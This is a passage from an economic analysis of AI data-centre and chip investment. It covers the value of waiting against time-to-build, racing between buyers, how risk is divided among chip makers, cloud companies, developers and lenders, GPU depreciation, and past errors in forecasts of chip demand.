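The models above mostly assume that a company can start earning as soon as it invests. In 1996, Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange added a building period. In their model, a company that waits for high prices can't profit from them until it finishes building, and prices may have fallen by then. A company that started earlier is ready for high prices, and if prices are low, it can limit its losses by closing or abandoning the project.

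*Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* reworks an earlier model so that it can be solved exactly. If building is quick, more uncertainty makes companies wait for higher profits before they invest. If building takes long enough, the profit they wait for first rises and then falls as uncertainty increases. The longer the building time, the wider the range in which more uncertainty speeds up investment. In a related model, *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that with a long enough building time and a discount rate of zero, a company should build at the same time and on the same scale as it would without uncertainty.

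Lead times for AI compute are long compared with how fast AI improves. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, they will grow a hundredfold during a two-year lead time. A buyer who waits three months to see the next model learns how good AI is now, but the chips it orders will have to run models from several generations later. Waiting also means missing the first months of any boom. In the data centre example, building now is better than waiting if starting late would lose the company more than 60 in the good case. That loss is a third of the data centre's value if the good case is worth 180, but only 6% if it is worth 1,000.

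### Payoffs that rise faster than prices

Uncertainty can also make an investment more valuable. Hartman (1972), in *The effects of price and cost uncertainty on investment*, and later Andrew Abel studied a competitive firm that can change the size of its workforce after it learns the price of its product. When the price rises, the firm earns more per unit and also produces more units. When it falls, the firm cuts production and so limits the damage. If labour accounts for a share a of production, profit is proportional to:

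price^(1 ÷ (1 − a))

With a labour share of two-thirds, profit rises with the cube of the price. If the price is always 1, profit is 1. If the price is 0.8 half the time and 1.2 the other half, it still averages 1, but profit is 0.51 or 1.73, which averages 1.12.

This effect is probably weak for AI data centres. Chips and buildings account for most of the cost, and when demand is strong the chips already run day and night, so the owner can't produce much more by adding staff or electricity. If the owner could adjust a fifth of its inputs, the same price swings would raise average profit by only 0.6%.

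Caballero (1991), in *On the Sign of the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, explains why Hartman and Abel reached the opposite conclusion from the economists who recommended waiting. He found that competition matters more than Hartman and Abel's assumption that firms can shrink as easily as they grow, which many readers had thought was the reason. A firm too small to affect the market price can buy equipment today without making next year's equipment less profitable, so uncertainty raises its investment even if it can never sell what it buys. A firm with market power lowers its own price when it expands and is stuck with unwanted capacity if it buys too much, so it holds back.

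By this argument, a neocloud that rents out standard GPUs at the market price has less reason to wait than a large developer with its own models. But all neoclouds face the same risk. New competitors keep the rental price from rising far when demand is strong, but the chips stay in the market when demand is weak, so the price can fall a long way. Caballero accepts that his result is doubtful when competition is perfect and investment is completely irreversible. *Cost uncertainty and the rate of investment* adds that uncertainty may reduce investment if the people who finance it dislike risk.

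Evidence from ordinary industries favours delay. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) tested these theories on a sample of US manufacturers and found that firms invested less when uncertainty was higher, with no sign of the effect that Hartman and Abel described. But most manufacturers are not racing to develop a new technology, so AI companies may behave differently.

### How well the case for waiting fits AI chips

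Waiting is worth less if a buyer can get its money back. If the company in the example could always sell its data centre for 100, building now would be worth 27. Waiting would be worth only 9 more, from the interest saved, and a modest first-year income from building now would outweigh that.

An AI company can probably recover much of its money if only its own plans fail, for example because it loses customers to a rival. It could sell its chips or rent them to a competitor, as SpaceX does to Anthropic. But if AI capability plateaus and disappoints everyone, all owners will want to sell at once. Bernanke points out that second-hand markets don't help then, because somebody still has to own the equipment and its price falls to what it is now worth. They help only when people disagree about what the news means.

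*A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* shows that when equipment resells for less than it cost, there is also a range of conditions in which a firm should neither buy nor sell. So after moderately bad news, chip makers could lose most of their orders while their customers kept using every chip they owned.

Other uses for spare chips have the same effect as a good resale price. Google and Meta can use them to improve search results or choose advertisements. If this raises the data centre's value in the bad case from 60 to 80, building now is worth 18 instead of 9. A neocloud has no such business and depends on finding another tenant.

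Scarce supply makes waiting more expensive. In the example, building now is better only if a buyer that waits would have to pay more than 160 for the same data centre. A premium of 50%, roughly what Anthropic seems to have paid for short-term compute, would not quite justify building early, because waiting is still worth 14 at a price of 150. But in a shortage, a buyer that waits may be unable to get chips at any price.

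Buyers can also commit in stages. Computing hardware makes up about 68% of the cost of an AI data centre, and the building and its power supply most of the rest. Suppose the company spends 32 now on the site and pays the other 68 for chips only if next year's news is good. This plan is worth 19, about twice as much as building everything now. It is better than simply waiting if a company without a site has more than a 48% chance of missing the opportunity. Anthropic does something similar when it secures space and power first and orders chips later. The plan works only if chips are available at short notice, so in a shortage the buyer also needs a place in the queue.

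It is less clear how much the leader in AI gains. Anthropic's growth in 2026 suggests that a few months with the best product can be worth a great deal, but customers switch models quickly and cheap open models keep catching up. A developer can therefore lose a lot by being late, which is a reason to have enough compute at all times. But being early doesn't secure the market, so it doesn't justify unlimited spending.

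### Whether AI becomes capable enough, and when

Buyers don't know how capable AI will become, or when. Doubt about capability affects the whole investment. If models never become reliable enough for most work, the chips, the building and the power connection will all be worth less than they cost. Doubt about timing mainly affects the chips, because they age quickly.

Suppose chips cost 100, last five years and earn 40 a year once customers arrive. At a discount rate of 10%, their profit depends on how long they stand idle first:

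| Customers arrive | Profit in today's money |
|---|---|
| At once | 52 |
| After one year | 15 |
| After two years | −18 |
| After three years | −48 |

A buyer that is certain of eventual demand can still lose half its money by buying chips three years too early. A building lasts for decades, so it loses much less of its useful life in that time. Doubt about timing is therefore a reason to secure land and power early and buy the chips as late as possible. But buyers can't wait until customers arrive to order chips, because chips have a lead time too.

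Firms also resolve the two kinds of doubt differently. A cloud company learns about timing from its customers' bills, so it can learn more by waiting another quarter. But nobody learns what a larger model can do until a developer trains one. Pindyck makes this distinction in *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1993), using the construction of nuclear power plants in the 1980s as his example. A firm can learn some things, such as the price of materials, by waiting, but it learns how much work the project will take only by doing it. In the second case, firms have a reason to start early, since they can stop if the early results are bad.

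This argument supports buying chips for research, but not buying a million chips to serve customers who may not materialize. Even in research, one developer can learn something from another's results. For example, when a rival releases a much better model, everyone learns that such a model is possible.

### A small chance of a very large payoff

Suppose a company can spend 100 on chips. There is a 10% chance that AI becomes extremely capable and the chips are worth 2,000 next year. Otherwise they will be worth 20. On average the chips will be worth 218 next year, or 198 when discounted to today, so buying them gains 98 on average. But the company has a 90% chance of losing most of what it spent.

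A company with 500 in cash can accept this risk because it would survive the loss. After the same loss, a company that borrowed the 100 at 10% would owe 110 next year and have only 20 to repay it. If bankruptcy would also destroy an existing business worth more than 120, the average loss would exceed the average gain, and the company should not buy.

Lenders would be unlikely to accept such a loan. To earn 10% on average on a loan of 100, they would have to charge a repayment of 920 in the good case. If they charged much less, they would bear most of the risk themselves. The borrower, particularly one with little to lose, could then profit from a gamble that was bad for everyone else.

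Even the rich company should check whether it can wait. If it could still buy the chips after learning that AI is extremely capable, waiting would be worth 173. Buying now is better only if the company has more than a 43% chance of losing the opportunity by waiting. A small chance of very capable AI can therefore justify large early spending, but only for a company that can afford to lose the money and would probably be too late if it waited.

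### What the largest buyers say and do

Asia Business Daily's *Overinvestment Is Better* reports that in July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. That was a reasonable judgement for Google, which could absorb the loss if it was wrong, but it may not have been for smaller companies.

Pichai later gave a more cautious view of the industry as a whole. He told the BBC that it can "overshoot" when it invests, and that no company, including Google, would be immune if the boom collapsed, according to Quartz. He compared AI to the internet, which attracted a lot of excess investment but still changed the world. This caution is compatible with his earlier view, because each company may be right to invest heavily even if together they end up with too much capacity.

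In October 2026 Alphabet still thought it was too early to slow down. Its president and chief investment officer, Ruth Porat, said the company was short of capacity and would increase spending significantly in 2027. Explaining why it had to invest ahead of demand, she said, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). This is the argument that long building times are a reason to invest early, and it is strong for data centres.

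Porat also responded to Christopher Wood of Jefferies, who thinks the most likely outcome of the AI boom is massive destruction of capital in the United States. Wood expects cheap Chinese open models to turn AI into a commodity. *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026) adds that one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, gets 70% of its use from outside China. Porat called it illogical to say that demand exceeds capacity but the investment can't earn a return.

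Her answer is only partly convincing. A shortage today shows that Google can find customers for the chips it has at today's prices. In the second quarter its cloud revenue rose 82% to $24.8 billion, and the division's operating profit more than tripled to $8.8 billion. But the chips Google orders now will compete with the chips its rivals have ordered. If all that capacity arrives at once and open models keep prices down, the return could be poor even though demand exceeded supply in 2026.

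Even Google now has less room for error than it had in 2024. Its parent, Alphabet, spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was minus $5.9 billion. Lake reports that this was Alphabet's first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public. Its long-term debt more than quadrupled in a year to about $98 billion, according to Shontell. In July, Alphabet raised its spending plan to as much as $205 billion, and its shares fell more than 6% the next day.

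Meta is under similar pressure. Its revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion in the third quarter, but its capital spending nearly doubled from a year earlier, which reduced its free cash flow (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Both companies are still much safer than the neoclouds, but AI is no longer a small investment they can fund from spare cash.

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September, less than the $50 billion or more it had forecast (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Its suppliers were late and Azure, its cloud business, grew 48%, so the shortfall was probably due to the delays rather than a decision to wait.

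The four largest hyperscalers together raised their spending plans during 2026 despite investors' doubts, so they didn't react to uncertainty by waiting. But AI also became more capable and brought in more revenue, which would have been a reason to spend more even without rivals. Their spending alone doesn't show how much of it comes from the fear of being late.

### When everyone hurries

Suppose two companies are considering the same market, which will be worth 360 next year in the good case and 120 in the bad case. A data centre costs 100 and can serve the whole market. Whoever builds first keeps all the customers, and if both build at the same time they share them equally. The company's gain in today's money is:

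| | The rival builds now | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| The company builds now | 9 | 118 |
| The company waits | 0 | 36 |

The company earns more by building now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and expect to gain 18 between them, when they could have expected 73 if both had waited. Half the time, they will have spent 200 to serve a market worth 120. Neither is making a mistake, since each expects a profit and would expect less by waiting.

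This is the best argument that AI companies are investing too much. It holds even if everyone is rational and no one overestimates AI, but it assumes that the companies are mostly competing for the same customers. If more compute instead lets them create new uses for AI, the market grows with the number of data centres, and the second one is not wasted.

Investment that is too high for investors may still be fine for everyone else. If two companies build where one would have been enough, customers pay less. Developers keep only part of the benefit of their research, so without a race they might invest less than would be best for society. Some of the investment goes to chip makers, who can charge more when their customers are all trying to buy at once.

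But a race also makes chip orders depend on the belief that the first to build will keep the customers. If the two companies stopped believing this, each would do better by waiting for next year's news. Their orders this year would fall from two data centres to none, although neither expected people to use AI any less. Evidence that followers can easily catch up could therefore reduce chip sales even while AI was improving quickly.

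## How risk is divided between chip makers, cloud companies, developers and lenders

Suppose an insurer doesn't know whether AI will be reliable enough by 2029 to settle most of its claims. It can wait to find out, because it pays for AI by the month. But its AI developer has to reserve compute for 2029 long in advance. The developer's cloud company has to order chips and lease a building, Nvidia has to order memory and processors, and TSMC has to decide now whether to build another plant. If AI turns out not to be reliable enough, one of these companies or their lenders will have paid for capacity that isn't needed.

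In *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes how each company tries to keep its profits and leave this risk to others. He wrote when the H100 was Nvidia's leading chip, and he thought the largest cloud companies were taking on most of the risk. Nvidia and the model developers have since taken on much more of it.

### Why suppliers build less than their customers want

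TSMC needs two to three years to build a new plant. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion on capital projects that year, up from $41 billion in 2025, which was itself a 37% rise on the year before. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected the spending to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Most of the new capacity would arrive in 2028 and 2029, and it would have to stay in use long after TSMC had filled the orders that justified it.

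TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that he too was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. He had spent three or four months questioning his customers and their customers, the cloud companies, partly because buyers who fear a shortage may order more than they need. The cloud companies told him that a lack of chips was holding them back. He also looked into the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems.

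Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital spending, so an empty plant costs almost as much as a full one. The newsvendor rule shows why TSMC and Nvidia would want different amounts of capacity even if they agreed on the forecast. Suppose a plant brings in $1.50 over its life for every $1 it costs, but nothing if it has no work. TSMC gains 50 cents on each dollar of capacity that customers need and loses the full dollar if they don't need it, so it should build up to the 33rd percentile of demand.

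Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a unit that costs $1 to make sells for about $4. Nvidia loses $3 of profit for each unit it is short and $1 for each unit left over, so it wants enough supply to meet the 75th percentile of demand. If demand could be anything from 100 to 200 units, all equally likely, TSMC would build capacity for 133 and Nvidia would want 175. Nvidia can close the gap by promising to pay for the other 42 units whether or not it needs them.

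Smaller suppliers also worry about expanding to meet demand that may not last. Cahn found that makers of diesel generators, cooling systems and transformers could hardly believe the size of the cloud companies' orders and were afraid to double their factories, so the cloud companies promised to buy several years of output. Firms that build data centres for cloud companies avoid almost all of this risk. They start construction only after a tenant has signed a lease for 15 or 20 years, at a rent high enough to recover their investment within that time.

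Nvidia made a similar promise in November 2026 to Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of a server. Nvidia said Kinsus would expand the capacity reserved for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level under a multiyear agreement. Kinsus expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and to have the extra capacity ready in the third quarter of 2028.

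### The cost of TSMC's caution

TSMC's capital spending fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, just as cloud companies began to spend heavily on AI after ChatGPT's release. Stratechery argues that this restraint caused the later chip shortage and shifted risk to the cloud companies. TSMC avoids the risk of empty plants, while cloud companies risk having too few chips and turning customers away. They notice this lost business less because it never appears in their accounts, but Stratechery thinks it could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade.

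On this view, pressing TSMC to build more won't help, because that means asking it to take back the risk. TSMC would build more only if it feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel. But a chip designer needs years to move a chip to another company's manufacturing process, and the chip may turn out worse. Each designer therefore prefers to stay with TSMC, although each would gain if some of the others left.

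The argument explains the shortage of processors well, but memory is also scarce, so more processors alone would not have produced many more finished accelerators. A chip maker can also survive missed sales more easily than an idle plant. If progress in AI stalls before 2028, TSMC's customers may be glad that it did not build all the capacity they asked for.

### Promises that move the risk

Take-or-pay contracts, such as Anthropic's with its three main cloud suppliers, leave the customer with the risk of unused capacity. The suppliers don't have to predict how many people will use Anthropic's models, but they do rely on Anthropic to pay. Such a contract protects a supplier well if one product fails and the developer has other income, but much less if AI as a whole disappoints, because the developer may then run out of money just when the supplier can't find another customer for the capacity.

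Prepayment avoids this problem because the supplier already has the cash when it starts to build. Nvidia prepays some of its suppliers. Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments at almost $145 billion in May. About $119 billion of that was purchase commitments, which leaves at most $26 billion for inventory and prepayments. Most of Nvidia's suppliers were therefore relying on its promise to pay later, which is reasonable because Nvidia is so profitable.

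A large company can also promise to buy whatever a smaller one fails to sell, as Meta has done with the neocloud Nebius. Marc Boroditsky, Nebius's chief revenue officer, told a panel held by The Information that the deal "allows us to utilize Meta's credit", because Meta has to buy any GPU capacity that Nebius can't sell to others. Nebius can still look for customers who will pay more, so under this part of the deal Meta gets extra capacity mainly when other customers don't want it.

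Neoclouds then borrow against such promises. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said on the same panel that lenders will always finance a data centre if a customer with a good credit rating has signed a contract for it. Cahn found that rental guarantees from large technology companies backed most loans for GPUs, and that many lenders saw these as loans to those companies, with the chips secondary.

Suppose a neocloud buys chips for $100 million, using $20 million of its own money and an $80 million loan. At 10% interest over five years, it has to pay the lender $21.1 million a year. A developer agrees to rent the chips for five years at a price that leaves $30 million a year after running costs. After one year AI disappoints, the developer goes bankrupt, and the chips can earn only $10 million a year for the other four years. The neocloud still owes $67 million, but the chips' remaining earnings are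 worth only $32 million in that year's money. The losses then depend on who has promised what:

| Protection | Neocloud | Lender | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | loses $11 million | loses $35 million | |
| A hyperscaler has promised to rent unused chips for $25 million a year | roughly breaks even | loses nothing | loses $48 million |
| The chip maker has guaranteed the loan | loses $11 million | loses nothing | loses $35 million |

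The guarantees shift losses from the lender to the guarantor, with little effect on the total. They may even lead to more bad projects, because a lender with a guarantee has less reason to check whether anyone will need the chips.

### Nvidia as its customers' guarantor

The chip maker in the example would still make money, because its gross profit on the original sale was about $75 million, more than twice what it has to pay under its guarantee. This helps explain why Nvidia has begun to support its own customers financially.

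Nvidia's largest guarantee is for OpenAI. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* quotes the terms from Colette Kress. OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Ohio from the developer SB Energy for 20 years, and Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion of the obligations for land, power and buildings. With limited exceptions, the site may contain only Nvidia equipment. The guarantee takes effect in stages, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

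Kress expects each generation of chips at the site to bring Nvidia $150–200 billion in revenue. At Nvidia's present gross margin, that would be $112–150 billion of gross profit, so a single generation could earn Nvidia more than it would lose by paying the whole guarantee. But OpenAI might have bought many of those chips without the guarantee, in which case Nvidia would have earned some of that profit anyway. OpenAI is also most likely to default if AI disappoints, when Nvidia's other customers would also be buying less.

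Nvidia supports neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips, by taking on some of their risk. According to 卜's *英伟达表外承诺飙升至5300亿美元*, it has promised to spend $36 billion on AI cloud services, which effectively guarantees demand for neoclouds, and has signed $20 billion of data-centre leases that it plans to pass on to them. If no neocloud takes over a lease, Nvidia will have to pay the rent. Some AI clouds also share their customer revenue with Nvidia. Nvidia keeps the money from an ordinary chip sale whatever happens to the chip later, but under these revenue-sharing agreements part of its income depends on whether people keep using the chip.

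Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia helps fund purchases of its own chips, which makes demand look stronger than it otherwise would. Insuring Nvidia's debt against default cost a record 0.82% a year in July (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*). If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies a yearly default risk of about 1.4%. Investors had become more worried, but they still thought Nvidia was very unlikely to default. Jensen Huang called the criticism "ridiculous". On 10 August, he announced a partnership with BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and four other financial firms to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The Ohio guarantee followed a week later.

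The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $530 billion of off-balance-sheet obligations in Nvidia's July accounts, up from $184 billion a quarter earlier. It expects Nvidia to earn $450 billion before interest, tax and depreciation in the year to January 2028 and thinks the company could take on more than $1 trillion of such obligations. That estimate depends on continued growth. SemiAnalysis left open whether Nvidia could meet all its obligations in a downturn, when its earnings would fall and its customers would need its guarantees most.

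### What Nvidia owes its suppliers

Most of these obligations are promises to buy memory, processors and manufacturing capacity. They have grown much faster than Nvidia's sales:

| End of quarter | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The October 2025 figure comes from Nvidia's filing, as quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, and the latest figure comes from Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Kress attributed the jump in July mainly to memory.

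In October 2025 Nvidia's commitments equaled about three fiscal quarters of its production costs. A year later they equaled more than 13 quarters of costs at the current rate. If sales grow as fast as Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028, $390 billion of commitments would cover about two years of production at that year's rate.

The promises also extend further into the future. In October 2025 Nvidia expected to pay nearly all of them by January 2027. Of the $279 billion it owed in July 2026, $92 billion was due by January 2027 and $87 billion in the following year, according to TrendForce. The remaining $100 billion was due in later years, when demand is much harder to predict. Kress said in November that the supply agreements run through the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

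If one customer cancels its order during a shortage, Nvidia can sell the chips to another, and nobody loses much. If many customers cancel at once, Nvidia still has to pay its suppliers unless it can renegotiate. It would first lose the profit on the chips, then the cost of any parts it could not use. Contracts with customers might cover some of the loss, but a chip maker may hesitate to enforce them against companies it hopes to sell to again.

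Nvidia suffered such a loss in 2025 with the H20, a chip it had designed for China. Demand collapsed after the US government began requiring export licences for the chip in April. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase obligations, nearly as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it had sold that quarter before the new rule. Without the charge, its gross margin for the quarter would have been about 71% instead of 61%.

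A similar loss on a tenth of the present commitments would cost Nvidia $39 billion, about half of its operating profit in the quarter to October 2026, which it could easily absorb. A loss on half of them would cost $195 billion, or two and a half quarters of profit at the October rate, and profits would already be falling. Memory may be easier to resell than a chip made for one country, but its price would drop if every AI company were cutting back.

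Memory makers and TSMC would lose next. Nvidia's purchase commitments protect them until the agreements end, but their new plants will last longer than that. If Nvidia needed less in 2031, it could sign smaller agreements, and its suppliers would have to find other orders to fill the plants.

Nvidia has another reason to commit so much. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that by reserving so much capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers, Nvidia keeps its rivals from getting enough. On that view, a commitment can be worthwhile even if Nvidia doesn't need all the parts. But before he resigned in November, Huang had apparently begun to doubt that the company could sustain this strategy.

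### How long a chip earns money

A company spreads the price of a server over the years it expects to use it, subtracting an equal part from its profit each year. Accountants call this depreciation. Google uses a period of six years for its servers, which is also a common assumption for GPUs, according to The Information. A longer assumed life raises the profit a company reports while the server is new.

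Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of servers that earn $15 billion a year after running costs:

| | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Profit or loss per year | $5 billion profit | $5 billion loss |
| Total over the servers' life | $30 billion profit | $15 billion loss |

If the company assumes the servers will last six years but they become worthless after three, it will report $5 billion of profit in each of those three years and then have to write off the remaining $30 billion at once. If it had changed the assumption earlier, its shareholders and lenders would have known sooner that it was losing money, but it would not have saved any money, because it paid for the servers at the start.

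Critics think that AI chips will lose their value in less than the six years companies often assume. Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, so chips bought in 2026 will soon compete with two newer generations. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) add in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that constant heat may cause chips to fail sooner. They warn that cloud companies may be overstating their profits, which could keep share prices too high and then make them fall sharply. But they think some of these worries are exaggerated because companies can move old chips to less demanding work.

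Neoclouds and Nvidia also argue that chips stay useful for many years. Robbins of CoreWeave said that Nvidia's V100 and A100, released in 2017 and 2020, still earn good returns. Nvidia said on its November 2025 earnings call, according to VectorShift's summary, that customers were fully using their Ampere chips, the generation that includes the A100. Both companies benefit if lenders believe that chips last a long time, but customers would be unlikely to pay to run a five-year-old chip unless it was still useful.

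Sales of new chips are weaker evidence. UBS's *Assessing AI fundamentals* points out that Nvidia still sold $2 billion of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in their thirteenth quarter. But that was less than 4% of its data-centre revenue at the time, so most buyers preferred a newer chip, even if owners of old ones kept using them.

### Can a rack pay for itself in a year?

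A chip's useful life matters less if the chip earns back its cost quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, land and cooling. Cloud companies quoted $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent one, while running it cost about $0.2 million a year. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that a rack in constant use pays for itself in about a year, though their figures imply five to eight months.

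But those rents work out at about $10.50 to $16 per GPU per hour, the public price for customers who rent on demand. Large customers negotiate lower prices under long contracts. In December 2025 UBS gave a range of $2 to $7 an hour for GPU rentals in general, against a cost of about $1.22 including depreciation. That range probably includes older and cheaper chips, so a new rack should rent for more than the bottom of it. The time a rack takes to pay for itself changes greatly with the price:

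| Rent per GPU per hour | Time to recover $4.5 million |
|---|---|
| $10.50 | 8 months |
| $7 | 13 months |
| $4 | 1.9 years |
| $2 | 4.2 years |

A rack that rents for $2, or for $4 but stands idle half the time, takes 4.2 years to pay for itself. Its owner loses money if it lasts three years and makes a profit if it lasts six. At $10.50, the owner would make a large profit even if the rack lasted only three years. The dispute over depreciation therefore matters most for companies that rent out chips at low prices, or will have to once the shortage ends.

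A short payback also doesn't mean a growing cloud company has cash to spare. If it buys twice as many racks every year, it has to use the income from last year's racks to fund a much larger order. Carpinelli and colleagues consider this a more serious concern than the accounting, because chips need replacing far more often than most industrial equipment. Even after growth stops, replacements will keep using up cash that a company with longer-lived assets could pay out to shareholders.

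### Why progress can shorten or lengthen a chip's life

An owner will normally switch off an old chip when it earns less than it costs to run. Better chips make this happen sooner by lowering the price of AI computation. Suppose an old chip does one unit of work an hour and costs 30 cents an hour to run, while a new chip does four units an hour and costs $4 an hour, including its purchase price. If anyone can buy new chips, competition pushes the price of a unit of work down to about $1, and the old chip still earns 70 cents an hour after running costs. If the next generation cuts the price to 25 cents, the old chip loses 5 cents an hour, and its owner should switch it off even if it still works.

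Better models can instead raise an old chip's earnings. If agents become good enough to take over many more tasks, customers may want more compute than all the new chips can provide. The price of a unit of work then depends on what customers will pay. At $3 a unit, the old chip earns $2.70 an hour, almost four times as much as before, even though a much better chip exists.

A chip's useful life depends on how quickly new chips arrive and how quickly better models increase demand. If models stopped improving while chip designers kept making progress, old chips would lose their value quickly. If models improved while a lack of memory limited chip production, even very old chips would stay in use. The A100 has lasted this long partly because of the chip shortage, so its long life doesn't prove that today's chips will still be earning money in 2032.

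A shortage of power can shorten a chip's useful life. If an old chip uses one kilowatt and a new one uses two, a site with no spare power has to switch off two old chips to make room for each new one. At $3 per unit of computing, the two old chips earn $5.40 an hour after running costs, while the new chip brings in $12 and costs $4, leaving $8. The owner therefore earns more by replacing the old chips, even though they are still very profitable. At $1 per unit, the owner does better to keep them, because they earn $1.40 an hour and the new chip only breaks even.

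Lenders face this uncertainty whenever a loan lasts longer than the customer's contract. In the earlier example, if the developer had rented the chips for three years and then left, the neocloud would still owe $37 million on its five-year loan. If a shortage kept the chips earning $30 million a year, the neocloud could easily repay the loan. If they earned only $10 million a year, their income over the last two years would be worth $17 million, less than half of the debt.

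## Why forecasts of chip demand miss

Every order, loan and supply agreement for AI chips depends on a forecast of demand. Since 2023 most of these forecasts have been too low, a few by more than half. They were all made during a single boom that has not ended, so the next error could easily be an overestimate.

### The record since 2023

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to grow by about 20% that year, but it grew by more than 50% both times (Goldman Sachs, *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026*, 2025). *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (Kindig, 2026) compares older forecasts for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft with their actual spending. Kindig owns Nvidia shares and thinks the estimates are still too low, but much of her data comes from Goldman Sachs and the data company FactSet. Morningstar also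 reports estimates from August 2025.

Two other forecasters made predictions specific enough to check. The chip maker AMD regularly estimates the whole market for AI accelerators, including its rivals' sales. In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. The scenario's estimates of chips and spending come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

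| What the forecast covered | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hyperscalers' spending in 2024 | Early estimates | $200 billion | $250 billion | +25% |
| Their spending in 2025 | September 2024 | $253 billion | $410 billion | +62% |
| | August 2025 | $350 billion | $410 billion | +17% |
| Their spending in 2026 | September 2024 | $284 billion | $730 billion | +157% |
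| | August 2025 | $402 billion | $730 billion | +82% |
| | November 2025 | $527 billion | $730 billion | +39% |
| AI accelerator market in 2025 (AMD) | August 2023 | $68 billion | $200 billion | +196% |
| | December 2023 | $130 billion | $200 billion | +54% |
| H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | 18 million | 16 million running, 20 million sold | −11% to +11% |
| AI data-centre spending in 2026 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | $600 billion | about $1 trillion | +67% |

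The $730 billion is the midpoint of the companies' October plans, since the year isn't over. The forecasts cover slightly different groups of companies, which could change the errors by a few percentage points.

Forecast errors shrink as the year gets closer, but they don't disappear. In January 2026 the four companies' own plans came to over $640 billion, and by October they planned to spend up to 14% more. Some of that increase bought no extra computing power. Amazon added $20 billion because memory had become more expensive.

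AMD revised its estimates even faster. In August 2023 it expected the accelerator market to grow 50% a year to $150 billion in 2027. Four months later it expected growth of 70% a year and $400 billion, according to Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate*. Bloomberg's headline called the new forecast "eye-popping" (*AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast*, 2023). AMD then predicted $500 billion for 2028, and by June 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, expected the market to pass that figure (King, 2025, *AMD says new chips can top Nvidia’s in booming AI chip field*). Its latest estimate is $1.4 trillion for 2030. A $1 trillion figure that AMD gave between these two estimates also covered ordinary processors and networking, according to CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share*.

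AMD now estimates the 2025 AI accelerator market at $200 billion, according to GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030*. That is about three times the $68 billion implied by AMD's August 2023 forecast, and already more than AMD first forecast for 2027. Part of the error was in AMD's estimate of the 2023 market, which it raised from $30 billion to $45 billion four months later. The larger part was in growth, which was about 110% a year instead of the forecast 50%.

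AMD gains if investors believe the AI chip market is large, yet its estimates of that market were still too low. When AMD raised them, analysts told Lisa Su, its chief executive, that the numbers seemed too high. In November 2025 she said AMD had turned out to be "closer to right than wrong", according to The Next Platform's *AMD* (2025).

Dean's forecast did best on the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and was running about 16 million. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so his forecast was right as far as anyone can tell.

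Dean was further off on spending. He expected $600 billion in 2026, while Goldman Sachs now expects about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide. If the industry adds 2.5 times as much computing capacity in 2026 as in 2025, the total will reach about 53 million H100-equivalents, a third more than the 40 million he forecast. That would explain part of his error on spending. The rest would come from the price of compute, which he expected to fall much faster than it has.

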